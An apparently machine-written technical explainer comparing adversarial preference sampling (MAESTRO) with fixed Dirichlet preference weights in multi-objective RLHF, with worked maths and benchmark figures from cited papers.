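# Adversarial preference sampling in reinforcement learning from human feedback, compared with fixed preference weights

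## Training one model on several rewards

Adversarial preference sampling trains a language model to serve several goals at once, such as being helpful and being harmless. Because the goals conflict, the model must be trained on many trade-offs between them, and the training algorithm must choose which one to use for each prompt. Most methods fix the probability of choosing each trade-off before training starts. Adversarial sampling adds a component, the adversary, that changes these probabilities during training to favour the trade-offs on which the model currently earns the lowest scores. Both approaches build on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) sets out the fullest version of adversarial sampling, a method called MAESTRO.

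### How RLHF works

RLHF trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, which is useful for qualities that nobody can write down as a rule. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first fine-tune a language model until it follows instructions. Next, annotators pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model to those choices. Finally, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. RLHF is now one part of a longer post-training process, which also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

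A reward model is usually a language model with a new output layer that returns a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. Developers commonly fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that an annotator picks response 1 over response 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A response that scores one point higher than another therefore has a 73% chance of being picked. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

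In reinforcement learning, a policy maps a situation to a distribution over actions. Here the policy π is the language model itself: the situation is a prompt, the action is a whole response, and the reward arrives once, when the response is complete. The reward model is only a proxy for human judgement, and hard optimization against it can produce text that scores well and serves people badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from a reference model π_ref, normally the model as it stood before this stage:

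maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). It is zero when the two models agree, and the coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes it. For each prompt, the ideal policy's probability for a response is the reference model's probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If one response scores a point higher than another, its odds relative to the other grow by a factor of about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 148 at β = 0.2.

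Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used a penalty coefficient of 0.001 and suspected that the penalty was unnecessary. Lee and colleagues used 0.2. The two coefficients are not directly comparable, because the strength of the penalty depends on the scale of the rewards.

Both teams optimize with proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO samples a batch of responses and computes an advantage for each token, which is how much better the outcome was than a separately learned value function predicted. It then raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative one. To keep any single batch from changing the policy too much, PPO tracks the ratio of a token's new probability to its probability at sampling time. Once that ratio has moved a set distance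 from 1 in the intended direction, the token stops contributing to the update. For example, with a distance of 0.2, a token with a positive advantage and a sampling probability of 0.10 stops contributing once its probability exceeds 0.12.

### Reward vectors and weights

A single score hides conflicts between goals, which can be severe. Lee and colleagues took responses from a model that had not been optimized for either harmlessness or helpfulness and scored them with a separate reward model for each goal. On BeaverTails, a dataset of largely harmful questions, the two reward models ranked a pair of responses in the same order only 26% of the time, compared with about half for two unrelated scorers.

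Multi-objective training keeps the scores separate in a reward vector (r₁, …, r_M), with one entry for each of M objectives. A second vector, w = (w₁, …, w_M), gives the weight of each objective. Its entries are non-negative and sum to 1. Papers in this field call w a preference, which is different from an annotator's preference between two responses. The set of all such vectors is the preference simplex, which is a line segment for two objectives and a triangle for three. At each vertex, one objective has all the weight.

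Linear scalarization reduces the reward vector to one number, the weighted sum w₁r₁ + … + w_M r_M. Suppose a user asks which animals they can hunt for fun, and the two candidate responses are a full list and a refusal. The scores below are invented, and the weights are in the order (harmless, helpful).

| Response | Harmless | Helpful | Weighted sum at (0.8, 0.2) | Weighted sum at (0.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
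| List of animals | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| Refusal | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.26 |

The refusal scores higher than the other response when harmlessness has 80% of the weight and lower when it has 20%. The two tie when it has about 57%.

These percentages can be taken at face value only if the rewards share a scale. If the helpfulness scores were multiplied by ten, the list would win even at (0.8, 0.2), by 2.04 to 0.92. For this reason, *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) rescales every reward to roughly the range from 0 to 1 before applying the weights.

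### What a weighted sum can and cannot reach

One policy Pareto-dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of outcomes that no available policy dominates, so any gain on one objective requires a loss on another. The goal of multi-objective training is to let users choose any point on the front.

Linear weights can miss outcomes on the Pareto front. For example, if the available outcomes are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.49, 0.49), all three lie on the front because none dominates another. With weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to 1, their weighted sums are w₁, w₂ and 0.49. The larger of w₁ and w₂ is always at least 0.5, so no choice of weights selects the balanced outcome, though many users might want it. If the balanced outcome were (0.51, 0.51), it would have the highest weighted sum for every w₁ between 0.49 and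 0.51.

*Vector Policy Optimization* (Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues, 2026) calls a response supported if it is the best choice for some range of weights. Unsupported responses lie in dents in the Pareto front. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) lists the inability to select them as a known limit of linear weights, but still uses linear weights because they are simple to implement and easy to interpret.

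In theory, randomization fills the dents in the front. A policy that tosses a fair coin to choose between (1, 0) and (0, 1) averages (0.5, 0.5), which dominates (0.49, 0.49) and removes it from the front. Lee and colleagues note that the supported part and the full front coincide when policies can mix freely in this way and the supporting weights are all positive, but they call this an idealization for any single network. A user who asked for balance also still gets one extreme or the other on each toss.

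A separate problem arises at vertices such as w = (1, 0), where the second objective has zero weight and a policy can neglect it without lowering its score. An optimum there is only guaranteed to be weakly Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative improves every objective at once. Changing how often training samples each w fixes neither problem, because training still optimizes a weighted sum each time.

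### One model that takes the weights as input

The direct way to serve many preferences is to train a separate model for each, but the number of models grows quickly with the number of objectives. With weights in steps of 0.1, there are 11 weight vectors for two objectives, 66 for three and 286 for four. Lee and colleagues needed about 102 GPU hours to train eleven such models on one pair of objectives, starting from a language model with 7 billion parameters. They trained a single model covering the same pair in about 9 GPU hours.

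That single model is a preference-conditioned policy: it receives w as part of its input and adapts its responses to it. For a language model the input can be ordinary text. Lee and colleagues begin the prompt with a prefix such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", follow it with a short description of each objective, and then add the user's question. A training step runs as follows:

1. Draw a weight vector w and write it into the prefix.
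2. Sample a response from the policy.
3. Score the response with every reward model.
4. Combine the scores with the same w, and update the policy.

Gupta and colleagues use a similar prefix, and they show the reward models only the original question. A response therefore earns the same scores whatever the prefix asked for, and the preference enters the reward solely through the weights. (Their update rule is direct preference optimization, or DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses instead of numerical rewards.)

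Lee and colleagues used the hunting question to evaluate their trained model under three preferences. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model listed deer, ducks, elk, bear and other game. At equal weights it gave a similar list and added advice about local laws and licences. With all the weight on harmlessness it declined to answer.

Good policies for similar preferences have much in common, and sharing one network avoids learning the common part again for each preference. But nothing in this setup forces the responses to depend on the prefix. De las Heras Molins and colleagues warn that a conditioned policy can do well on the field's standard metrics even if it is insensitive to the preference input. Such a policy is in effect trained on the average weight vector, because averaging a weighted sum over many draws of w gives the weighted sum at the average w. That average is (0.5, 0.5)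 under any sampling scheme that treats two objectives alike.

For a conditioned policy, the scalarized return J_w is the sum of the model's expected rewards, weighted by the preference w, when its prefix contains w. The preference therefore sets both the trade-off requested of the model and the weights used to score the result.

### Three meanings of "fixed"

Writers use "fixed weights" for three different arrangements. In ordinary post-training, as Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues describe it, a developer chooses one weight vector and trains one model to maximize the weighted sum of the rewards. Users cannot change the weights. In the original form of multi-objective RLHF, the vector is also fixed before each training run, but the developer trains a separate model for every vector that someone may want, and each user gets the model that matches their request.

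A conditioned policy meets many weight vectors within a single run, so no vector is fixed. The developer fixes the sampling distribution p from which the vectors come, and training maximizes the average return under it:

maximize E[J_w], with w drawn from p

Gupta and colleagues try several distributions, keep the one that gives the best results on a task, and hold it constant throughout training.

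Adversarial sampling replaces the fixed distribution p and can leave the prefix, the weighted sum and PPO unchanged. In MAESTRO, an update rule called online mirror descent changes the distribution while the model trains. Adversarial and fixed sampling are therefore two ways of training a conditioned policy, and a developer who wants the same trade-off for every user doesn't need either one.

### The Dirichlet distribution

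Both kinds of sampling need a distribution over the simplex, and the common choice is the Dirichlet distribution. It has one positive parameter per objective, α = (α₁, …, α_M), and its density at w is proportional to

w₁^(α₁ − 1) · w₂^(α₂ − 1) · … · w_M^(α_M − 1)

If S is the sum of the parameters, the weight on objective i has mean μ_i = α_i/S and variance μ_i(1 − μ_i)/(S + 1). The ratios between the parameters determine the mean weights, and for given means, a larger S makes the draws cluster more tightly around them. For example, α = (8, 2) and α = (80, 20) both have mean (0.8, 0.2), but the standard deviation of each weight is 0.12 with (8, 2) and 0.04 with (80, 20).

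When all the parameters are equal, the distribution favours no objective, and their shared value determines how often it samples extreme weights rather than balanced ones. Lee and colleagues compare their adversary with three such fixed settings for two objectives. All three have mean (0.5, 0.5), but they train the model on very different mixes of weights.

| α | Shape of the density of w₁ | Standard deviation | Draws with w₁ between 0.4 and 0.6 | Draws with one weight above 0.9 |
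|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | U-shaped, highest at the ends | 0.35 | 13% | 41% |
| (1, 1) | flat | 0.29 | 20% | 20% |
| (5, 5) | a hump in the middle | 0.15 | 47% | 0.2% |

The last column matters most for a user who wants nearly all the weight on one objective. Lee and colleagues update the policy on batches of 64 prompts. With α = (0.5, 0.5), about 26 prompts in each batch have a weight above 0.9, compared with about one prompt in every nine batches with α = (5, 5).

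## Deciding whether fixed weights are enough

An adversary complicates training, so a developer should first check whether a simpler method already serves users well. The simpler methods differ in how many models they train and which weight vectors they use in training.

### The fixed options and their costs

The most thorough option is a separate PPO run for each weight vector, an approach called multi-objective RLHF (MORLHF). Each model learns a single trade-off, which makes MORLHF the usual baseline for other methods. A user whose weights fall between two trained vectors has to use the nearest model.

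Rewarded Soups trains one expert per objective, so two objectives need two runs. It serves a request for weights w by averaging the experts' parameters:

θ(w) = w₁θ₁ + … + w_Mθ_M

At preference weights of (0.8, 0.2), each parameter is 80% of the harmless expert's value plus 20% of the helpful expert's value. The experts must share an architecture and a starting point. In *Panacea*, Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024) object that no model is trained at the intermediate preference weights, so nothing ensures that the averaged model is good there. Gupta and colleagues add that merging parameters for each query takes a lot of computation when users ask for many different preference weights.

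Bone Soups trains each expert on a skewed mixture of the rewards instead of a single reward, and accounts for the skew when it merges the experts. Lee and colleagues used a skew of 0.7, with one expert at (0.7, 0.3) and another at (0.3, 0.7). They found that the front collapsed at some skews, including 0.6, which the original Bone Soups paper recommends.

*Rewards-in-Context* (RiC; Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) avoids reinforcement learning by putting target scores in the prompt and fine-tuning the model on responses that earned those scores. When a user later supplies weights, a formula converts them into target scores using the range of each reward. Yang and colleagues report that RiC used about 10% of the GPU hours of a multi-objective reinforcement learning baseline. In Lee and colleagues' tests, it used about 20% of the compute needed for eleven MORLHF models.

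Three other methods train a conditioned model on weights from a fixed distribution:

- **Panacea** builds the weights into the network. It adds small trainable matrices to each layer, and w sets the strength of some of their components. Training samples the simplex uniformly, with extra draws at the vertices.
- **MO-ODPO** is Gupta and colleagues' prompt-based method. It draws the weights from a Dirichlet distribution and rounds them to one decimal place.
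- **Conditional Language Policy (CLP)** mixes a set of parameters for each objective, much as Rewarded Soups does, but trains the sets together on sampled weights. Its distribution is uniform.

Lee and colleagues measured the training cost of several methods on the same hardware, for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails.

| Method | Models trained | Weights practised | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
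| MORLHF | 11 | one vector per model | 101.9 |
| Rewarded Soups | 2 | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 18.5 |
| Bone Soups | 2 | (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7) | at least 18.8 |
| RiC | 1 | reward targets from the data | 20.1 |
| Panacea | 1 | fixed distribution | 20.4 |
| MAESTRO | 1 | adversarial distribution | 9.0 |

Each MORLHF model and each Rewarded Soups expert took about 9.3 hours to train. MAESTRO took 9.0 hours, about as long as one PPO run, so its time saving comes from training one model once. The adversary adds a little work because MAESTRO generates 8 extra responses to update it for every 64 responses that train the policy. Training the same model with a fixed Dirichlet distribution should take slightly less time. RiC and Panacea took longer because they used additional training stages or epochs.

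### How methods from 2026 choose their weights

Fixed sampling remains common in newer work. *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) introduces LambdaMix, which trains one small add-on module (adapter) per objective and mixes the adapters in the proportions given by the weight vector w. Training cycles through four vectors on a fixed schedule: (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and one random draw. At step s of 500, LambdaMix raises each entry to the power s/150 and rescales the entries to sum to 1.

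The power is zero at the start, so all four vectors begin at (0.5, 0.5). The two that move toward the vertices have about 98% of their weight on one objective by step 30. If the random draw were (0.7, 0.3), that vector would reach those weights at step 150 and finish near (0.94, 0.06). The weights change during training, but the developer sets their whole path in advance, and the model's scores don't affect it.

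Outside language models, Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (*A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, 2026) sample preference weights uniformly from a simplex trimmed so that every objective keeps some minimum weight. They replace the weighted sum with a smooth formula that emphasizes the objective with the largest weighted shortfall from its ideal value. For problems with finitely many states and actions, they prove that each preference in the trimmed simplex has a single best outcome and that this outcome changes gradually with the preference.

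A fixed distribution of preference weights works better when the best outcome changes gradually with the weights, because training on one preference is then likely to help with nearby ones. A weighted sum doesn't guarantee this. If the only outcomes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the best one switches abruptly as w₁ passes 0.5.

Lee and colleagues also discuss RMOD, a 2026 method that does search for worst-case weights, but only while generating text from a frozen policy. The search therefore does not affect what the policy is trained on.

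### The case for a fixed distribution

Suppose a developer knows how often users will ask for each trade-off, perhaps from usage logs. If p is that distribution, then E[J_w] with w drawn from p is the average return across users, and sampling w from p during training optimizes exactly that average. An adversary would shift training toward trade-offs that few users ask for, which would lower the average return if the model cannot serve every request equally well.

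A fixed distribution is also easier to run because it has no adversary to tune and the training objective stays the same throughout. When the average reward falls, the developer can look for a fault in the policy, whereas with an adversary the reward may fall only because the sampled weights have become harder.

Theory offers further support. Let V\*(w), the attainable value, be the highest scalarized return that any policy in the class can reach at w. No policy can exceed it, so for any distribution p,

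E[J_w] ≤ E[V\*(w)]

The two sides are equal only if J_w = V\*(w) for almost every w that p can produce. Suppose a single conditioned model can reach V\*(w) at every w. That model maximizes the average under every p, and if p covers the whole simplex, any other maximizer must match its returns at almost every w. Uniform, centred and edge-heavy sampling would therefore all lead to the same returns.

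Zhong and colleagues prove that, for Panacea, maximizing the average recovers the entire Pareto front for almost every preference. They assume that the model can reach the optimum at every preference and that its policies can represent any distribution over responses. They call these assumptions easy to satisfy, but a real training run also has to find the optimum. One pass through the 30,000 BeaverTails training prompts, at 64 prompts per batch, is only about 470 batches. With so few batches, the sampling distribution affects which preferences the model learns well.

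Preset weights can still work well in practice. Karouzos and Aletras trained a 27-billion-parameter model to solve maths problems while following instructions about format, length or word use. As they shifted weight from compliance to accuracy across eleven settings, accuracy rose from 47% to 95% and compliance fell from 98% to 75%, with neither trend reversing at any step.

On a helpfulness and harmlessness task, changing the adapter mixture after training had little effect on a 9-billion-parameter model trained only with preference weights of (0.5, 0.5). Its average helpfulness score moved within a range of 0.12, compared with 1.93 when the training weights followed LambdaMix's timetable. Varying the weights during training made a large difference, and the variation did not have to come from an adversary.

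Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues consider it reasonable to train directly on one weighting if the developer knows it is the one that matters and the model gives a single answer. They found an exception for systems that generate many candidates and keep the best. They trained a model to write several answers at a time and rewarded each set for containing a good answer under many weightings, drawn from a fixed uniform distribution over the simplex. On a maze task, the best of 30 candidates from this model scored 0.593 on average, compared with 0.432 for a model trained on the exact weighting used in the test. A model trained with random weights but without the set-based reward also scored 0.432.

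### Why one setting does not suit every task

A fixed distribution becomes a problem when nobody knows which one to use. Gupta and colleagues varied the Dirichlet concentration on two datasets and found that the best value differed between them. On Anthropic-HH, with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, the best value was 1.0, and lower values produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but could not balance the two. On TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts to summarize, the best value was 0.7, and higher values produced a model that made much the same trade-off whatever the weights.

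Lee and colleagues saw a similar reversal with a different base model and PPO instead of DPO. On HH-RLHF (the same dataset as Anthropic-HH), the centred setting (5, 5) was the best of their three fixed settings for harmlessness and helpfulness. It was the worst for humor and helpfulness because the front collapsed, while (0.5, 0.5) recovered the front. MAESTRO matched or beat all three settings on both pairs.

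The strength of the conflict between the rewards may explain the pattern. Harmlessness and helpfulness conflict strongly. A model can do well at extreme weights by simply answering or refusing, so it needs training at balanced weights to learn compromises. When the conflict is weaker, small changes in balanced weights hardly affect which response wins. For two equally variable rewards with a correlation of −0.65, the weighted sums at (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) have a correlation of 0.68. If the rewards' correlation is −0.35, that figure rises to 0.85. Training then does little to make the model change its answer unless it also includes extreme weights. This conjecture is based on a handful of reward pairs, but it fits both teams' results.

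According to Lee and colleagues, the CLP paper also reports that a prompt-conditioned baseline was particularly sensitive to the distribution and became easier to steer as the distribution narrowed.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that developers can easily avoid collapse by choosing a suitable distribution for each task. This is practical with two objectives. Trying three concentrations at about 9 GPU hours each would take about 27 hours, roughly a quarter of the GPU time MORLHF needs. The search might also find a better setting than the fixed ones in Lee and colleagues' comparison, which left a wide gap between (1, 1) and (5, 5) and included no setting that favours one objective.

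The search becomes harder with more objectives. Trying three values for each Dirichlet parameter gives 9 combinations for two objectives, 27 for three and 81 for four. Lee and colleagues also argue that the difficult weights shift as the model improves, and that fixed values cannot account for this.

The front can also collapse for reasons other than a poor distribution. Lee and colleagues reimplemented MO-ODPO and tried three concentrations, three learning rates and two penalty strengths, but the front stayed collapsed. They attribute this to their setting, and mainly to a base model that was not steerable enough. Because MO-ODPO learns only from comparisons, the model learns nothing from the prefix if the same response wins at every weighting.

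Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues saw a similar failure in a conditioned model on their maze task. The model's behavior no longer depended on the requested weighting, so it scored 0.205 with both the test weighting and random ones.

How the model receives the weights also matters. On the helpfulness and harmlessness task, Karouzos and Aletras compared LambdaMix with a model that received the weights in its prompt. Both were trained on 32,000 responses, but the prompted model's helpfulness score covered a range of only 0.30, compared with 1.93 for LambdaMix. A developer whose model doesn't respond to its weights should therefore check the base model and the form of conditioning before concluding that the distribution is the cause.

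### How an average can hide a rare region

A model that follows its weights can still perform poorly on some of them, because training maximizes an average over the weights. Lee and colleagues show this with a lemma that divides the simplex into a common region A and a rare region B, where ε is the probability that the training distribution draws from B. The lemma compares two policies. The even policy returns u on A and v on B, with v no greater than u. The lopsided policy returns Δ more on A and Δ less on B.

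The lopsided policy gains Δ with probability 1 − ε and loses Δ with probability ε. Its advantage on average is

(1 − ε)Δ − εΔ = (1 − 2ε)Δ

which is positive whenever ε is below one half. Both policies have their lowest return on B, where the lopsided policy is worse by Δ. Training on the average therefore favours the lopsided policy, while a comparison at the worst preference favours the even one.

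With u = 1, v = 0.5, Δ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the returns are:

| Policy | Region A (90% of draws) | Region B (10% of draws) | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Lopsided | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.11 | 0.3 |
| Difference | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.16 | −0.2 |

If a change gains g on A and loses ℓ on B, the average rises as long as ℓ is less than g(1 − ε)/ε. At ε = 0.1, training will reinforce a change that loses almost 9 points on B for each point it gains on A.

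This ratio shows how much protection a Dirichlet distribution gives to users with extreme preferences. If B is the set of two-objective weight vectors with one weight above 0.9, then under α = (0.5, 0.5) a policy can lose about 1.4 points on B for each point it gains elsewhere without lowering the average. The figure is 4 under uniform sampling and more than 500 under α = (5, 5).

The lemma assumes that the model faces such a choice. If one policy could return 1.2 on A and 0.5 on B, it would win on both criteria. A fixed distribution would still favour the even policy if it put more than half its draws in B, but the developer would have to know where B is before training, and the results on humor and helpfulness suggest that this is hard to guess.

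Whether the lopsided policy is a mistake depends on what p represents. If 10% of real users are in B, the policy makes 90% of users better off at the expense of the rest, and some developers may accept that tradeoff. If p is only a convenient default, the 10% figure doesn't describe real users, so it doesn't justify making anyone worse off.

### Measuring the conflict before training

One can quickly check whether the choice of distribution is likely to matter by generating responses from the fine-tuned model across a range of weights, before any reinforcement learning, and scoring them with every reward model. The next step is to calculate how often two reward models put a pair of responses in the same order, along with the Spearman correlation, which compares their full rankings on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). The responses in a pair should answer the same prompt, because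 a policy controls only the response.

Lee and colleagues obtained these figures:

| Dataset | Pair of rewards | Same order | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Harmless–Helpful | 26.1% | −0.66 |
| HH-RLHF | Harmless–Helpful | 26.0% | −0.65 |
| BeaverTails | Humor–Helpful | 35.6% | −0.43 |
| HH-RLHF | Humor–Helpful | 38.3% | −0.35 |
| TL;DR | Summary–Faithful | 43.6% | −0.19 |

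On TL;DR, one reward scores how well a summary captures the post and the other penalizes claims that the post does not support. These rewards conflict much less than harmlessness and helpfulness, and Lee and colleagues found little trade-off between them with any method. With a different reward model for summary quality, the correlation between the rewards was again about −0.19. With that reward model, MAESTRO gave nearly identical responses at every weighting, and even separate MORLHF models differed only slightly. When rewards conflict this little, no sampling distribution can improve the results much.

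When the rewards agree, there is even less to gain over fixed weights. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tested their method on UltraFeedback, a general dataset of prompts, using five rewards that rose and fell almost together. The method's best candidates scored no higher than those from models trained on a single combined reward.

Two rewards can still trade off when their correlation is near zero. Suppose the rewards are jointly normal under the reference model, with variances of 1 and correlation ρ. With a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal policy raises the mean of the first reward by (w₁ + ρw₂)/β. Moving all the weight from the second objective to the first changes that mean by (1 − ρ)/β. This change is 1.65/β at ρ = −0.65 and still 1.19/β at ρ = −0.19, and it reaches zero only at ρ = 1. By this calculation, the TL;DR front should have been fairly long, so something other than correlation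 must have helped to shorten it.

When the correlation is weak, a more direct test is to train one model at each vertex and compare their average scores on both rewards. For two objectives, this takes as much compute as Rewarded Soups, about 18.5 GPU hours in Lee and colleagues' setting. If the two models score almost the same on both rewards, uniform sampling is enough.

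## Choosing what the worst case ranges over

If a fixed distribution serves some users badly, a developer can train for the worst case instead of the average. The worst case could range over the objectives, the groups of people behind the feedback, the preferences a user can request, or the distributions that training can sample from. Each choice leads to a different adversary, and most of the early work deals with policies that never receive the preference weights.

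### Policies that do not receive the weights

If a policy responds in the same way whatever the weights, its expected rewards J₁, …, J_M are fixed numbers. Every weighted sum of them satisfies

w₁J₁ + … + w_M J_M ≥ (w₁ + … + w_M) · min J_m = min J_m

with equality when the lowest-scoring objective has all the weight. The minimum over the simplex is therefore always at a vertex, and it equals the score on the worst single objective. For example, a policy with expected rewards of 0.9 and 0.3 returns 0.6 at equal weights and 0.3 at (0, 1), and no preference gives a lower figure.

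The rewards need a shared scale, as they do in a weighted sum. *MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) points out that if one reward is below the others for every response, the max-min policy depends largely on that reward. The paper corrects for this by subtracting β · log E[e^(r/β)] from each reward, where E averages over the reference model's responses. After the shift, no reward can be lower than another for every response. But the shift does not change each reward's spread, so a reward with a large spread can still dominate.

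In 2024, two teams defined the worst case over groups of people. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) addresses the problem that a single reward model averages everyone's judgements. It proves a lower bound on what a group loses under such a model. The bound rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the population shrinks.

The method sorts annotators into a preset number of clusters and fits a reward model to each one. Training then alternates between finding the group whose reward model gives the current policy the lowest average score and taking a PPO step to improve that score. The adversary therefore puts all its weight on one group at a time. The method can protect only the groups that the clustering finds, so it gives no separate protection to a minority inside a larger cluster.

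Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, using GPT-4 to simulate the annotators and judge answers to 50 prompts. Across three pairs of groups, the trained policy beat the original model in 54.5% to 60% of comparisons for every group. When they instead trained with a single reward model, fitted to data with a 10:1 majority, the policy won only 45% to 46% of comparisons for the minority.

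Part of that difference comes from the data, because the MaxMin reward models were trained on an even mix of users. A single reward model trained on an even mix reached 52% to 54% for the same groups, so the max-min method itself adds 2 to 8 percentage points. With only 50 prompts, the smaller gains are weak evidence.

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to DPO. (The paper abbreviates the method to GRPO, which more often stands for group relative policy optimization, an unrelated algorithm.) The adversary keeps a weight for each group. At each step it draws a comparison from one group, multiplies that group's weight by an exponential function of the loss, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. The group's weight then sets the size of the policy update, so groups with persistently high losses gradually gain influence.

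Ramesh and colleagues prove that, for convex, bounded losses, the gap to the best possible worst-group loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps. Halving the gap therefore takes four times as many steps. The proof covers fine-tuning the last layer of a language model alone, but not fine-tuning the whole network.

This policy's prompt includes a group label but not the adversary's weights, so each group's loss is still a fixed number for a given policy. The worst weighting therefore still puts all the weight on one group.

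In an experiment with Gemma-2B and survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, the adversary raised the weights of the two groups that started with the lowest accuracy. The final model had a lower worst-group loss and a higher worst-group accuracy than one trained without the adversary. Ramesh and colleagues caution that the max-min objective may be too conservative and reduce average performance. They also expect little benefit when the groups are similar in size and difficulty.

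### Why the weights can still settle in the middle

The vertex argument holds for one policy at a time. During training the policy responds to the adversary, and the weights can then settle inside the simplex. Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, show why with a small example. An agent can choose among three actions with rewards (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). If it picks the best action for each weight vector, it earns

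V\*(w) = 3 · max(w₁, w₂)

This is lowest at (0.5, 0.5), where it equals 1.5. In general, V\* is convex because it is a maximum of linear functions of w, so its lowest point can be anywhere in the simplex.

The policy that maximizes the lower of the two objectives picks the first two actions with equal probability, which gives (1.5, 1.5) on average. Knowing that (0.5, 0.5) is the worst weighting is not enough to find this policy, because always taking the first action also earns a weighted sum of 1.5 under that weighting but earns nothing on the second objective. Park and colleagues break the tie by adding an entropy bonus, a small reward for randomness, which leads to a policy close to the equal mix.

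The algorithm alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the weights to reduce the value the policy can attain. It was tested on a simulated junction with heavier traffic from the north and south, where each objective was to reduce waiting on one of the four roads. The weights on the north and south roads averaged 0.43 and 0.30. The return on the worst road was −1,455, compared with −2,397 when all four roads had equal weight.

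Wang and colleagues use the same exchange of minimum and maximum for language models. They start with a separately trained policy π_k for each of K objectives and show that the max-min policy's probability for a response is proportional to

π₁^λ₁ · π₂^λ₂ · … · π_K^λ_K

where λ is the worst-case weight vector. The adversary only has to find λ, so combining the policies needs no further reinforcement learning.

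Weights can also change during training without an adversary. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) train one policy that does not take the weights as input. In their main method, an objective gains weight when its gradient is large or points in the same direction as the gradients of the other objectives. An objective with a low score gains no weight if the model cannot currently learn much from it.

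Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. The model quickly learned to be concise, so the weight on conciseness soon fell to about 0.2, while the weight on accuracy kept growing. With group relative policy optimization, average accuracy was 0.836, equal to the best of three fixed weightings, and responses averaged 650 tokens, compared with at least 831 under the fixed weightings. A second method keeps the developer's weights and multiplies the whole reward by a larger factor when the latest checkpoint extends the Pareto front.

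### Adversaries that act while the model writes

Two other methods leave the model's parameters alone and search for difficult weights as it generates text. Robust Multi-Objective Decoding (RMOD) first appeared in a preprint by Son, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*. It is for cases where nobody knows the user's weights. A value function for each objective estimates the final reward if the frozen model completes the response from its current point. At every decoding step, RMOD proceeds as follows:

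1. Estimate the value of each possible continuation on every objective.
2. Find the weights that minimize the best KL-penalized value attainable at this step.
3. Make continuations with a high weighted value under those weights more likely.

The search in the second step is a convex problem with one variable per objective. The practical version samples several blocks of text and keeps the one with the best value under the worst-case weights. Son and colleagues report that this version's responses beat those of the unmodified model more than 57% of the time on UltraFeedback and 70% of the time on a helpfulness and harmlessness dataset.

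Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *MATO*, start from weights that the user supplies. They need no reward models: to score an objective, they compare the model's token probabilities with and without a description of that objective in the prompt. If R_k is the score that objective k has accumulated so far, its new weight is proportional to

w_k · e^(−R_k/τ)

Objectives that have done well so far lose weight, and a larger value of the parameter τ keeps the weights closer to the user's request. If the user asks for (0.8, 0.2) and the first objective is one point ahead, the weights become about (0.60, 0.40) at τ = 1 and (0.77, 0.23) at τ = 5. An objective that the user gives zero weight stays at zero.

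Luo and colleagues tested MATO on 945 queries, each with four requested qualities such as conciseness. GPT-4o rated each response from 1 to 5 on each quality, and they averaged the responses' lowest ratings. On Llama-3.1-8B, MATO averaged 3.22, compared with 3.10 for the strongest competing method and 2.96 for simply listing the qualities in the prompt. On Qwen3-8B, MATO led the strongest competing method by only 0.03.

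These methods suit a developer who cannot retrain the model, but they add work to every response.

### Policies that receive the weights

For a preference-conditioned policy, the expected rewards themselves depend on w, so w enters the return twice:

J_w = w₁J₁(w) + … + w_M J_M(w)

The vertex argument therefore no longer applies. For example, with Park and colleagues' three actions, an ideal conditioned policy takes the first action when w₁ is larger and the second when w₂ is larger.

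| Policy | Return at (1, 0) | Return at (0.5, 0.5) | Return at (0, 1) | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first action | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss, whatever the weights | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
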